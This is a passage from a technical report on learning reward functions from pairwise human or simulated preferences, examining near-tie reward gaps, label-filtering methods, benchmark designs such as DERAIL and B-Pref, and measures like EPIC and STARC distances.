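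The researchers then used the answers to learn rewards with the standard loss, under the preference model that the intervention was meant to encourage. They counted "no preference" as half a vote for each option and dropped "can't tell" answers. The fourth column of the table shows whether the preference model predicted people's choices better than it did in a control group, and the last shows whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often.

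| Intervention | Intended way of judging | Participants (with / without) | Choices closer to the model? | Better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | no, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
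| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | no clear change | yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | yes (p < 0.05) | yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | slightly, not significant | yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as relatively small. In a further test, which used a version of the game with random outcomes, rewording produced no significant shift towards either intended way of judging.

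Training also made people more willing to decide. In the control group, 27 of 500 answers were "can't tell", compared with 9 after training in regret and 3 after training in partial return. But a decisive answer is useful only if the learner can recover the reward from it. Training in partial return made people's choices fit that model better but made the learned rewards worse, which the researchers attribute to the identifiability problems of partial return.

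The tests probably overstate statistical significance, because they treated all 500 choices as independent although only ten people made them. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants from the rewording experiment, mostly for poor understanding or inattention, so the results describe unusually careful labellers. They did not analyse near ties separately in any of the experiments. Training people to calculate may well improve their judgement of small differences in a game with known points, but people comparing two essays have no such points to add up.

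### Keeping only the clear pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, remove close comparisons from the data without asking people for anything new. They train a reward model on all the labels and compute each pair's *preference difference*, the absolute difference between the model's two scores for the pair. They then keep the pairs with the largest differences and train a new reward model on them with the usual loss.

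They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, and trained three language models with the resulting rewards. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one people had chosen in the dataset. For the two reduced datasets, it gives the best result among several sizes.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences (share kept) |
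|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50%) |

Picking the best size on the test data inflates the results for both reduced datasets, but the filtered data beat random subsets at nearly every size. Keeping less than about half of the pairs usually lowered performance again.

The discarded labels were poor. When GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each, it agreed with the human label on 83 per cent of the fifth with the largest differences, but on less than half of the fifth with the smallest. Many of the labels in that last group were probably mistakes, and a flexible model can waste capacity fitting them. Reward models trained on the filtered data also tend to have larger differences between scores, which Razin and colleagues showed can speed up training.

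The theoretical argument for the filter is weaker. Lin and colleagues compare the loss from a single label with the loss from infinitely many labels on the same pair, and conclude that the error is smaller when preferences are clearer. When people choose the better option and the model's gap Δ is correct, the squared error for one pair is (Δσ(−Δ))². This is 0.002 for a gap of 0.1, rises to 0.08 for a gap of about 1.3, and falls again for larger gaps. Near ties therefore contribute very little of the error. Lin and colleagues reach their conclusion by averaging σ(−Δ)² and Δ² separately, as if they were unrelated.

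The filter can raise average performance without resolving near ties because the average hardly depends on them. Confusing the kitchen with the hall lowers the reward by at most 0.1 per choice, so correcting a few errors on clear pairs outweighs guessing at random on many close ones. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out human comparisons, but its *calibrated accuracy* rose. This is the average probability the model gave to the option people had chosen, and it also rises when a model simply becomes more confident.

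The filter removes the direct evidence about near ties. If each room has its own reward, the learner must infer the gap between the kitchen and the hall from comparisons with the study, which takes about five times as many answers. If a feature varies only within close pairs, its weight cannbe identified from the filtered data, no matter how much is collected. The filter also relies on the first model's scores to identify close pairs. If that model has not learned to detect a dangerous dose, it gives both medical answers similar scores, and the filter may discard the comparison that could have corrected the error.

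### The cost of resolving a gap of 0.1

When the reward gap is 0.1, it takes about 1,080 yes-or-no answers for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose people instead rate how much better the kitchen is than the hall, in the same units as the reward gap, with normally distributed errors of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One rating has the right sign only 54 per cent of the time, but the average of n ratings has a standard error of 1/√n, so its sign is right 95 per cent of the time when n = (1.645/0.1)², or about 271.

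With a standard deviation of s, the number becomes 271s²:

| Standard deviation of a rating | Ratings needed | Binary labels that one rating replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 16 |
| 1 | 271 | 4 |
| 1.81 | 890 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2,435 | 0.4 |

The third row is a useful benchmark because 1.81 is the standard deviation of the impressions that produce binary choices in the Bradley–Terry model. A person who reported those impressions perfectly would reduce the number of labels the learner needs by less than a fifth, about as much as a well-used "equal" button does. Ratings reduce the number much more only if rating makes people judge more carefully.

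Each rating also takes longer than a binary choice. If a choice takes 10 seconds and a rating takes 20, the binary labels take 3 hours to collect, and ratings with a standard deviation of 1 take 1.5 hours. The two methods take the same time when the standard deviation is about 1.4. This break-even point is the same for every small gap, because the numbers of ratings and binary labels both grow with the inverse square of the gap.

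## How benchmark environments are built

Experiments with people can rarely show whether a learner recovered the true reward function, because a person's true reward function is unknown. Researchers therefore often write a reward function, hide it from the learner and have a program answer the comparisons. Four designs from 2020 to 2023 show the main ways of doing this, and parts of them are still used in papers from 2026. The designs differ greatly in how many near ties they contain and in how the program answers them.

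### The common recipe

Most benchmarks follow the same steps:

1. Choose an environment, such as a grid or a simulated robot.
2. Write a ground-truth reward and hide it from the learner.
3. Draw pairs of segments from recorded or newly generated behaviour.
4. Let a simulated teacher label each pair using the hidden reward.
5. Let the learner fit a reward to the labels and, usually, train a policy on it.
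6. Score the result, usually by how much true reward the policy earns.

The second and third steps determine how much two segments differ in reward, and the fourth determines how noisy the teacher's comparisons of them are. If the teacher makes Bradley–Terry errors, the noise also depends on the scale of the reward. A teacher with β = 1 picks the better of two segments 99.3 per cent of the time if their partial returns differ by 5, but only 62.2 per cent of the time if the designer divides all the rewards by ten.

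Segment length also affects the size of reward differences. If one gait earns a walking robot 0.80 per step and another earns 0.81, the gap in total reward is 0.01 for single steps, 0.25 for 25-step segments and 0.5 for 50-step segments.

The source of the segments can matter even more. Suppose a designer saves nine versions of a policy during training, which earn 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 per step, and draws 25-step segments from all of them at random. In eight pairs out of nine, the segments come from different versions and their total rewards differ by at least 2.5, so the teacher ranks those pairs correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. If all the segments came from the last version, most pairs would be close. When a learner's queries use segments from its latest policy, more of the pairs are close as the policy stabilises.

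The fifth and sixth steps do not change the true reward gaps, but they affect whether anyone notices that the learner got the small ones wrong. A policy can earn nearly all the available reward despite these errors, which is one reason some researchers measure distances between reward functions instead of the reward a policy earns.

### DERAIL's small diagnostic tasks

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of very small tasks, each meant to test one ability. They compare the tasks to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. A failure in a task with three states usually has only one cause, unlike a failure in a realistic robot simulation, which can have many.

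| Task | What it tests | Size | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Actions with uncertain outcomes | 4 states, 5 steps | 1 at the goal, −100 in a trap, otherwise 0 |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Episodes that can end early | 3 states, up to 10 steps | 1 everywhere, or −1 everywhere |
| NoisyObs | Ignoring irrelevant inputs | 5 × 5 grid, 20 random inputs, 15 steps | 1 at the centre, otherwise 0 |
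| Branching | Exploration | 10 choices between 2 actions | 1 after ten right choices, otherwise 0 |
| Parabola | Continuous actions | 20 steps | Minus the squared distance from a curve |
| LargestSum | Many inputs | 50 numbers, 1 step | 1 for picking the half with the larger sum |
| InitShift | A new starting point | 7 states, 2 steps | 1, −1, −1 and 2 at the four end points |
| ProcGoal | Positions not seen in training | Goal 10 moves away, 30 steps | Minus the distance to the goal |
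| Sort | Comparing numbers | 4 numbers, 8 swaps | Change in how many are in place, plus 1 when sorted |

In RiskyPath, a safe route reaches the goal in two moves, while a shortcut leads to the goal or a trap with equal probability. The appendix lists different transitions that would make the trap unreachable, so anyone rebuilding the task should follow the main text.

Freire and colleagues tested several methods that imitate an expert, along with the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. The comparisons came from the ground-truth reward and contained no errors. Each method ran 15 times on each task, for 500,000 steps per run, and the researchers scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and an expert scored 1.

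On the two EarlyTerm tasks, the comparison method matched the expert in some runs and a random policy in others. The implementation compared segments of equal length, and every state in these tasks has the same reward, so all the comparisons were ties. The reward model therefore kept its random initial values, which determined whether the agent ended the episode early. More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change which of two equally long segments has the higher total.

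In Branching, a random policy makes all ten right choices once in 1,024 attempts on average. Until it does, every segment has a reward of 0 and every comparison is a tie. The comparison method did worse here than the imitation methods, which could copy an expert's route. In InitShift, the comparison method was the only one tested that succeeded, because the expert starts from a different place and never visits the part of the tree where the learner has to act, so its behaviour contains no useful information.

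Exact ties are also common in NoisyObs. In 92 per cent of random pairs of single cells from the 5 × 5 grid, both cells have the same reward. Freire and colleagues tested how irrelevant inputs affect learning by varying the number of these inputs from 5 to 500 on a 7 × 7 grid, with 24 runs for each setting. More irrelevant inputs lowered the best results but also made results less variable, and the average was higher with 50 inputs than with 5.

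Freire and colleagues think the extra randomness made the policy's behaviour, and therefore the questions, more varied. A learner that generates its own questions can get stuck. If it reaches a good state it has never asked about, its reward model gives that state a more or less random value, often lower than that of a familiar state. The policy then learns to avoid the good state, so the learner doesn't ask about it. When the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time while collecting segments, results on every task were about the same or much better. Tien and colleagues later tested irrelevant inputs in more realistic robot tasks.

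Most rewards in these tasks are whole numbers, so ties are common but near ties are rare. In LargestSum, picking the half with the larger sum earns 1 and picking the other earns 0, even if the sums are 12.50 and 12.51. Parabola is an exception, because its reward gaps shrink quickly as the agent gets closer to the curve. An agent 0.2 away loses 0.04 per step, and one 0.1 away loses 0.01. But the teacher makes no errors even when the gap is small, so the tasks do not test whether a learner can handle noisy answers about small gaps.

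### B-Pref and its simulated errors

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added the errors. They used two walking robots, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The learner could ask up to 2,000 questions about 50-step segments in the walking tasks and up to 20,000 about 25-step segments in the arm tasks. The simulated teacher answers each question as follows:

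1. If the higher of the two partial returns is below a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the partial returns differ by less than an equal threshold, it answers "equal", which counts as half a vote for each segment.
3. Otherwise, it picks a segment with the Bradley–Terry probability for a given β. It can give less weight to earlier steps.
4. It reverses its choice with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, five of which differ from the errorless one in a single respect.

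| Teacher | Setting | Human habit it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite | None |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Noisy judgement |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Accidental slips |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Refusing to compare two failures |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Calling similar segments equal |
| Myopic | Each step back in time counts 0.9 times as much | Remembering mostly the end of a clip |

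The paper's appendix lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which is presumably an error, since that value would make the teacher identical to Oracle. The Myopic teacher puts slightly more than half of the total weight on the last seven of the 50 steps.

The skip and equal thresholds are both

0.1 × (H/T) × R,

where H is the segment length, T is the episode length and R is the average return of the current policy. This is a tenth of what the policy earns in an average segment. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy earns 40 per episode early in training. The threshold for 50-step segments is then 0.2. Once the policy earns 800, the threshold is 4, and the teacher calls two segments equal even if one earns 3.9 more than the other.

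By this report's measure, a gap of 3.9 is far from a near tie. The Stoc teacher would pick the better segment 98 per cent of the time. The Equal teacher calls the same pair a tie, yet at a gap of 4.1 it always picks the better segment. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of picking the better segment would instead rise smoothly with the gap. The formula also assumes that returns are positive. If the policy's average return is negative, the threshold is negative too, and the teacher never answers "equal".

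The Skip teacher also removes close pairs, although it checks only whether the higher partial return is below a threshold. If rewards are never negative, both partial returns in a skipped pair lie between 0 and the threshold, so they differ by less than the threshold. An Equal teacher with the same threshold would label all of these pairs equal.

Lee and colleagues introduced the moving threshold because reward scales differ between environments. However, they kept β at 1 in every environment, so the Stoc teacher is noisier where rewards are numerically smaller. If a method performs well with Stoc on one task and badly on another, the cause may simply be a difference in noise level.

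In tests with ten runs for each setting, PEBBLE did better in most environments than an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle, even though Oracle's answers contain more information about small reward gaps. This is possibly because an errorless answer about a tiny gap pushes the learner to make that gap larger, just as it would if the gap were large.

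Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare ways of choosing questions. With 2,000 questions on Quadruped, asking about the pairs the learner was least certain about produced more "equal" answers than asking about random pairs, but led to a higher return. They expect the reward model to learn more from uncertain pairs. The "equal" answers came from the threshold rule and contained no random error, so the result does not show that human answers about close pairs would be as useful.

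Recent work reuses and alters these teachers. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained policies for populations of 12 and 100 simulated users, each with a preferred speed and sometimes a preferred energy use or height. They ran every experiment twice, once with error-free labels and once with noise from B-Pref. With 12 users and ordinary reward learning, average satisfaction under noise fell from 0.341 to 0.311 on a HalfCheetah speed task but rose from 0.250 to 0.309 on the corresponding Hopper task. These are averages over three runs, so chance may explain part of the increase.

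Their reward models also score a segment by its average reward instead of its sum. For 25-step segments, this divides every predicted gap by 25, so the fitted rewards must be 25 times as large to fit the same answers. Kim and Choi rescale each reward model before training a policy, which removes the effect. Li and colleagues changed the types of error. Their uniform noise works like the Mistake teacher, while their other kinds of noise concentrate the errors on certain pairs.

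### Datasets on which the reward hardly matters

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked which of the standard datasets for this purpose could test reward learning at all. They took 17 tasks from D4RL, a popular collection, and replaced all the rewards by zero, or by the average reward in the dataset. They then compared the resulting policies with one trained on the true rewards and with a random policy. Their measure of how much the substitution hurts is

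(true − best of the others)/(true − worst of the others),

where "true" is the return from training on the true rewards, and "the others" are the returns from zero rewards, average rewards and acting at random. A negative result counts as zero.

| Dataset | True rewards | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
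| Traffic merging, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Hopper, medium data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |

On several datasets, a reward that carries no information works about as well as the true one. Offline methods avoid actions that differ much from the recorded ones, so a dataset of good behaviour produces a good policy almost regardless of the reward. Shin and colleagues show this exactly for advantage-weighted regression, the method used to produce these figures. It imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better. If all rewards are zero, all the weights are equal and the method copies the data.

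Even a constant reward can help a policy learn the task. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive constant gives longer episodes a higher total reward, so the policy learns to stay upright.

An all-zero reward makes every comparison a tie. If a policy trained on it does as well as one trained on the true reward, the policy's return can't be used to tell whether a learner recovered any of the reward differences. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20 per cent degradation and kept five tasks: two mazes, the traffic task, HalfCheetah with random data and a kitchen task. The last two are doubtful choices. HalfCheetah only just reaches the threshold, and the kitchen task has the same printed returns as another kitchen task with zero degradation, so the difference between them is lost in rounding. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

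The test makes later scores easier to interpret. Shin and colleagues trained reward models on error-free comparisons, choosing pairs on which several models disagreed. They used a scale where the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. On the smaller maze, the learned reward scored 93.5 with at most 15 comparisons, while a reward of zero everywhere scores only 10. On HalfCheetah with mixed data from training, which failed the test, the learned reward scored 100.0, but a reward of zero everywhere scores about 93.

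Passing the test shows that some reward differences matter for the task, but not that small ones do. In a maze, for example, learning roughly where the goal is may be enough.

Shin and colleagues also built tasks in which the recorded data contain no complete example of the desired behaviour. In one, the data are 1,000 random attempts, each 200 steps long, at balancing a pole on a cart. A policy trained from comparisons kept the pole balanced for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the data. In a small pilot study, six people compared segments from the medium maze, and the best resulting policy scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 achieved by training with the true reward.

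Kim and Choi found in 2026 that the public offline datasets did not cover enough styles of movement for their users, so they made their own. They trained ten policies per environment with various target speeds, recorded nine versions of each, and added segments from a random policy. Mixing weak and strong policies provides good coverage but also makes many of the comparisons easy.

### A delivery task with human labels

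Knox and colleagues studied human participants in an environment with a known reward. The participants watched a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid, where each move subtracts 1 on a white road and 2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The episode ends with +50 at the destination or −50 if the van hits a sheep. Coins stay in place, but the van cannot gain reward by revisiting them because each coin at best offsets the penalty for the move.

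The researchers taught participants this reward, expressed in dollars, through instructions and practice drives, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They removed people who failed a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. They counted "same" as half a vote for each segment and dropped "can't tell" answers.

Every reward in the task is a whole number, so two segments either tie exactly or differ by at least 1 in partial return. At a gap of 1, a simulated teacher with β = 1 chooses correctly 73.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over 11 such answers is correct 95 per cent of the time. The task therefore has no pair like the kitchen and the hall. Participants may have been less sensitive to a dollar than this simulated teacher, which would make a one-dollar gap harder for them to detect.

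The human answers are most informative about what people respond to when partial returns are close. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by 1 or 2 dollars, people tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position, with rank correlations of about 0.3 or more. The average loss on the answers was 0.62 for a preference model based on partial return, 0.57 for one based on regret and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54, 57 and 50 per cent for the answers people gave. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because even the best prediction of a "same" answer has a loss of 0.69.

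When Knox and colleagues divided the answers into ten sets of about 181, the regret model and the partial-return model both led to near-optimal driving every time. With sets of 18 to 91 answers, the regret model succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model, and without that batch it produced policies worse than random driving.

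Knox and colleagues also generated 100 random grids and trained each preference model on labels it had generated itself, with and without noise. The regret model reached near-optimal driving more often for every dataset size. In their experiments on EARS, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also test both errorless and noisy labels, citing Knox and colleagues for the errorless ones. They again use a program as the teacher, but replace the grid with simulators of a pandemic, diabetes treatment and motorway traffic, in which an observation contains between 50 and 312 numbers.

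### How a benchmark can hide near ties

For the kitchen and the hall, the different teachers lead to very different conclusions about how hard a gap of 0.1 is to learn.

| Teacher | Answer about the kitchen and the hall | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | Right 52.5% of the time | 1,080 |
| Errorless | Always right | 1 |
| Errorless, with 10% slips | Right 90% of the time | 3 |
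| Neutral below a threshold higher than 0.1 | Always "equal" | No number is enough |
| Discards the pair | None | No number is enough |
| Bradley–Terry, average probability set to 0.9 | Right 70% of the time | About 15 |

A simulated teacher that never makes errors labels a pair correctly whether the rewards differ by a millionth or by 10. A learner tested only on such labels may seem to need few comparisons, even if people's answers about the same pairs would be almost random. Adding random errors to the labels barely changes this, because the errors are as rare for small differences as for large ones.

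When a benchmark labels a pair neutral or discards it, the learner can rank the two options only through other comparisons. The learner may still score well, since confusing the two loses little reward in most tasks.

For their noisy labels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiplied the ground-truth reward by a constant chosen so that the average Bradley–Terry probability across pairs of trajectories was 0.9. Unlike with β = 1 in B-Pref, the noise then does not depend on the units of the reward. The questions in EARS are about invented outcomes, and the true reward applies only to real ones, so they first fitted a substitute reward that ranked 500 real trajectories as the true reward did. They later used the same 500 trajectories to score the learned reward, so the teacher's labels were already adapted to the test.

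If a teacher picks the higher-reward option with an average probability of 0.9, the share of near ties in the data can still vary widely. The average is 0.9 when every pair has a reward gap of 2.2 and there are no near ties. It is also 0.9 when a fifth of the pairs are exact ties and the teacher is certain about the rest. If the gaps follow the positive half of a bell curve and the average probability is still 0.9, about 1.5 per cent of the gaps are below 0.1 and 15 per cent are below 1.

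Fixing the average also makes the difficulty of one pair depend on all the others. In the flat, the designer has to multiply the rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 by about 8.5 to bring the average over the three pairs to 0.9. The gap between the kitchen and the hall is then 0.85, and ranking them takes about 15 answers. If the designer adds a flooded cellar with a reward of −10, the three comparisons with the cellar are very easy and raise the average, so the designer has to lower the multiplier to about 2.55 to keep the average at 0.9. Ranking the kitchen and the hall then takes about 166 answers, eleven times as many as before.

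Adding very bad behaviour to a benchmark makes its small reward differences harder to learn, even though the reported noise level stays the same. Publishing the distribution of reward differences, in units of the teacher's noise, would let readers see this effect.

### An illustrative design

The following grid world is an illustration, not an existing benchmark. It is designed to let an experimenter vary the reward gap, the feature dimension, the correlation between features, and the teacher's noise one at a time.

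The grid has 50 × 50 cells. In a walled-off corner, a robot must move to one of two docks, A or B, and stay there. The learner sees comparisons only between random pairs of the other cells and must infer from them which dock is better, so both the number of features and their correlation affect how hard the task is.

Each cell has four features. The designer scales them so that the difference between two random cells has mean 0 and variance 1 in every feature, with no correlation between features. The hidden weights are (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0), so only the first and third features affect the reward. Dock A is one unit higher than dock B in the first, third and fourth features and one unit lower in the second, so its reward is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 higher.

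The teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood. The comparisons have a typical gap of 0.5, which is small enough to use the formulas for near ties. If z is the difference in features between the docks, the number of comparisons after which the learner picks the right dock 95 per cent of the time is about

n ≈ 10.8 × zᵀΣ⁻¹z/(βΔ)².

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences, and Δ is in units of the noise at β = 1. If the features are uncorrelated, zᵀΣ⁻¹z equals the number of features. The table gives the predictions.

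| Setting | Δ | Features | Correlation of first two | β | Predicted comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 88 |
| Smaller gap | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4,330 |
| More features | 0.7 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2,210 |
| Correlated features | 0.7 | 4 | 0.99 | 1 | 4,460 |
| Noisier teacher | 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1,410 |

The designer changes the third weight from 0.3 to −0.3, which shrinks the reward difference between the docks to 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The typical gap in the training comparisons stays at 0.5. The 96 extra features differ by one unit between the docks, but their weight is 0, so they change neither the docks' rewards nor the training gaps. The correlation doesn't change the training gaps either, because the second feature also has a weight of 0. The true requirements should be up to about 12 per cent higher than in the table, because the training comparisons are not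 exact ties.

A grid with 100 features needs more than 100 cells. The differences between the cells of a 10 × 10 grid span at most 99 of the 100 directions, so a failure to recover the reward could mean either that learning is slow or that no amount of data can identify the reward. Each setting also needs many runs with fresh answers to measure the success rate precisely. For an observed rate near 95 per cent, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 200 runs and about 7 points with 10.

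Two changes to the design would hide the effects it is meant to measure. If the teacher compared the docks directly, about 22 answers would be enough at a gap of 0.7, regardless of the number of features or how strongly they were correlated. If the teacher never erred, shrinking the gap from 0.7 to 0.1 should increase the number of comparisons only about sevenfold instead of 49-fold, because a learner can locate the boundary between better and worse much faster from errorless labels than from noisy ones.

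A final setting tests an error that more data cannot correct. The designer keeps the smaller gap and makes the first two features perfectly correlated in the training cells, so the comparisons determine only the sum of the first two weights, which is 0.4. A learner with a small penalty on large weights splits this sum evenly and estimates the weights as (0.2, 0.2, −0.3, 0). It therefore rates dock A 0.3 below dock B, although dock A is 0.1 better. With more comparisons, the learner picks the wrong dock more consistently.

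## How to tell whether the reward was recovered

In the grid with two docks, the experimenter only has to check which dock the learned reward ranks higher. In most tasks, no single check shows whether the reward was recovered, so researchers use more general measures. They count how many held-out comparisons (ones the learner did not see) the learned reward predicts, compare its ranking with the true one, compute a distance between the two reward functions, or train a policy on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. These measures treat small reward differences so differently that a learned reward can score almost perfectly on one and poorly on another.

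### Two wrong rewards for the flat

The true rewards of the hall, kitchen and study are 0, 0.1 and 1. The table shows scores for two of the learned rewards from the start, one that swaps the hall and kitchen and one that values the kitchen far too highly. Each pair of rooms is assumed to have the same number of test comparisons.

| Measure | True reward | Swapped (0.1, 0, 1) | Kitchen too high (0, 0.6, 1) |
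|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on error-free labels | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Accuracy on Bradley–Terry labels | 65.6% | 63.9% | 65.6% |
| Average loss on Bradley–Terry labels | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.644 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Pearson distance | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| True reward lost per step, all rooms open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward lost per step, study locked | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| True reward lost per step, sticking study door | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

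Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The swapped reward orders two of the three pairs correctly, so it scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rewards. The distance runs from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. The swapped reward has a correlation of 0.98 with the truth.

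Measures of order detect the swap but not the error in the kitchen's value. The Pearson distance detects both errors but is smaller for the swap. Training a policy with all the rooms open detects neither error.

The Pearson distance also shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the kitchen had a reward of 0.01, swapping it with the hall would produce a distance of only 0.009. Adding the flooded cellar, which has a reward of −10, to the original three rooms also cuts the distance, from 0.09 to 0.008, because the cellar dominates the correlation. Kendall's measure has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the size of the gap. Swapping the kitchen with the study, which gives rewards of 0, 1 and 0.1, also scores 0.33, although the robot loses 0.9 in reward per step. The Pearson distance for that swap is 0.82.

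### The ceiling on accuracy

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward predicts only 52.5 per cent of people's choices between the kitchen and the hall, and no reward function can be expected to do better. The swapped reward predicts 47.5 per cent and a coin flip 50 per cent, so a perfect result and a completely wrong one are both within 2.5 percentage points of guessing.

For a mixed test set, the ceiling is the average of σ(Δ) over its pairs, which is 65.6 per cent in the flat. An accuracy of 65 per cent would therefore be nearly perfect there, but poor on a dataset where most gaps exceed 5. The swapped reward scores only 1.7 percentage points below the ceiling. Both rewards make the same predictions about the study, so the true reward scores higher on a test set only if most answers about the close pair favour the kitchen. To make this happen 95 per cent of the time, the test set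 needs 1,080 comparisons of that pair, or about 3,240 in total, which is as much data as it takes to learn a gap this small from noisy labels.

A benchmark's designer can avoid this problem by scoring the learned reward on how well its ordering matches that of the ground-truth reward, even if the training labels contain errors. When the labels come from people, the designer can at least estimate the ceiling by asking two labellers about each pair. If the labellers are interchangeable and agree on a share a of pairs, the ceiling lies between a and 1/2 + √((a − 1/2)/2). The disagreement rate of about 25 per cent that Rajaram and colleagues cite would put the ceiling between 75 and 85 per cent, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

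Average loss does depend on the sizes of the gaps, because it is computed from the predicted probabilities. However, the swap raises it by only 0.002, which sampling noise can easily hide.

### Distances between reward functions

Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number leave the best policy unchanged, so a distance between reward functions should ignore both. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to do this. It first replaces the reward R(s, a, s′), for moving from state s to s′ by action a, with

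R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a random action A. Suppose shaping takes 5 off the reward for every move out of the kitchen. For such a move the first term falls by 5, but the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by 5, so the two changes cancel. The other terms remove the effect of shaping on the destination and any added constant. The EPIC distance is then the Pearson distance between the two adjusted rewards, taken over a chosen collection of moves called the coverage distribution.

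In the flat, the adjusted reward for a move is γ times the destination's reward, minus a constant. If moves end equally often in each room, the EPIC distance of the swapped reward is therefore the same 0.09 as before. If 90 per cent of moves end in the study and the rest are split evenly between the other rooms, the distance falls to 0.06. If all moves end in the hall or the kitchen, the two rewards are perfectly negatively correlated and the distance is 1. Readers can therefore learn little about near ties from an EPIC distance reported without its coverage distribution.

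The choice of moves used to compare two rewards can also hide large errors. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a task in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to a goal. They wrote a reward that matched the true one except near a distant "mirage" state, where it was higher than at the goal. Measured over a random policy's moves, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 of a reward learned from comparisons. But a policy trained on the mirage reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Adding an expert's moves to the random ones raised the mirage reward's distance to 0.397.

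Gleave and colleagues also prove that training on the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K depends on how much more often the two optimal policies make particular moves than the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage of the flat's nine moves and γ = 0.9, K is 9, ‖R‖ is 0.58 and the bound for the swapped reward is about 76. No policy in the flat can lose more than 10, so the guarantee becomes useful only at much smaller distances.

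Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the reward instead of the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies. Their STARC distances also ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a given environment, the most someone could lose by relying on the wrong reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. This worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

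A STARC distance depends on which moves are possible, so locking the study changes it. In one version, the distance between the swapped reward and the true reward is 0.18 when all rooms are open and 2, the maximum, when only the hall and kitchen are accessible. The EPIC distance remains 0.09 unless the experimenter changes the coverage, and it can also depend on impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

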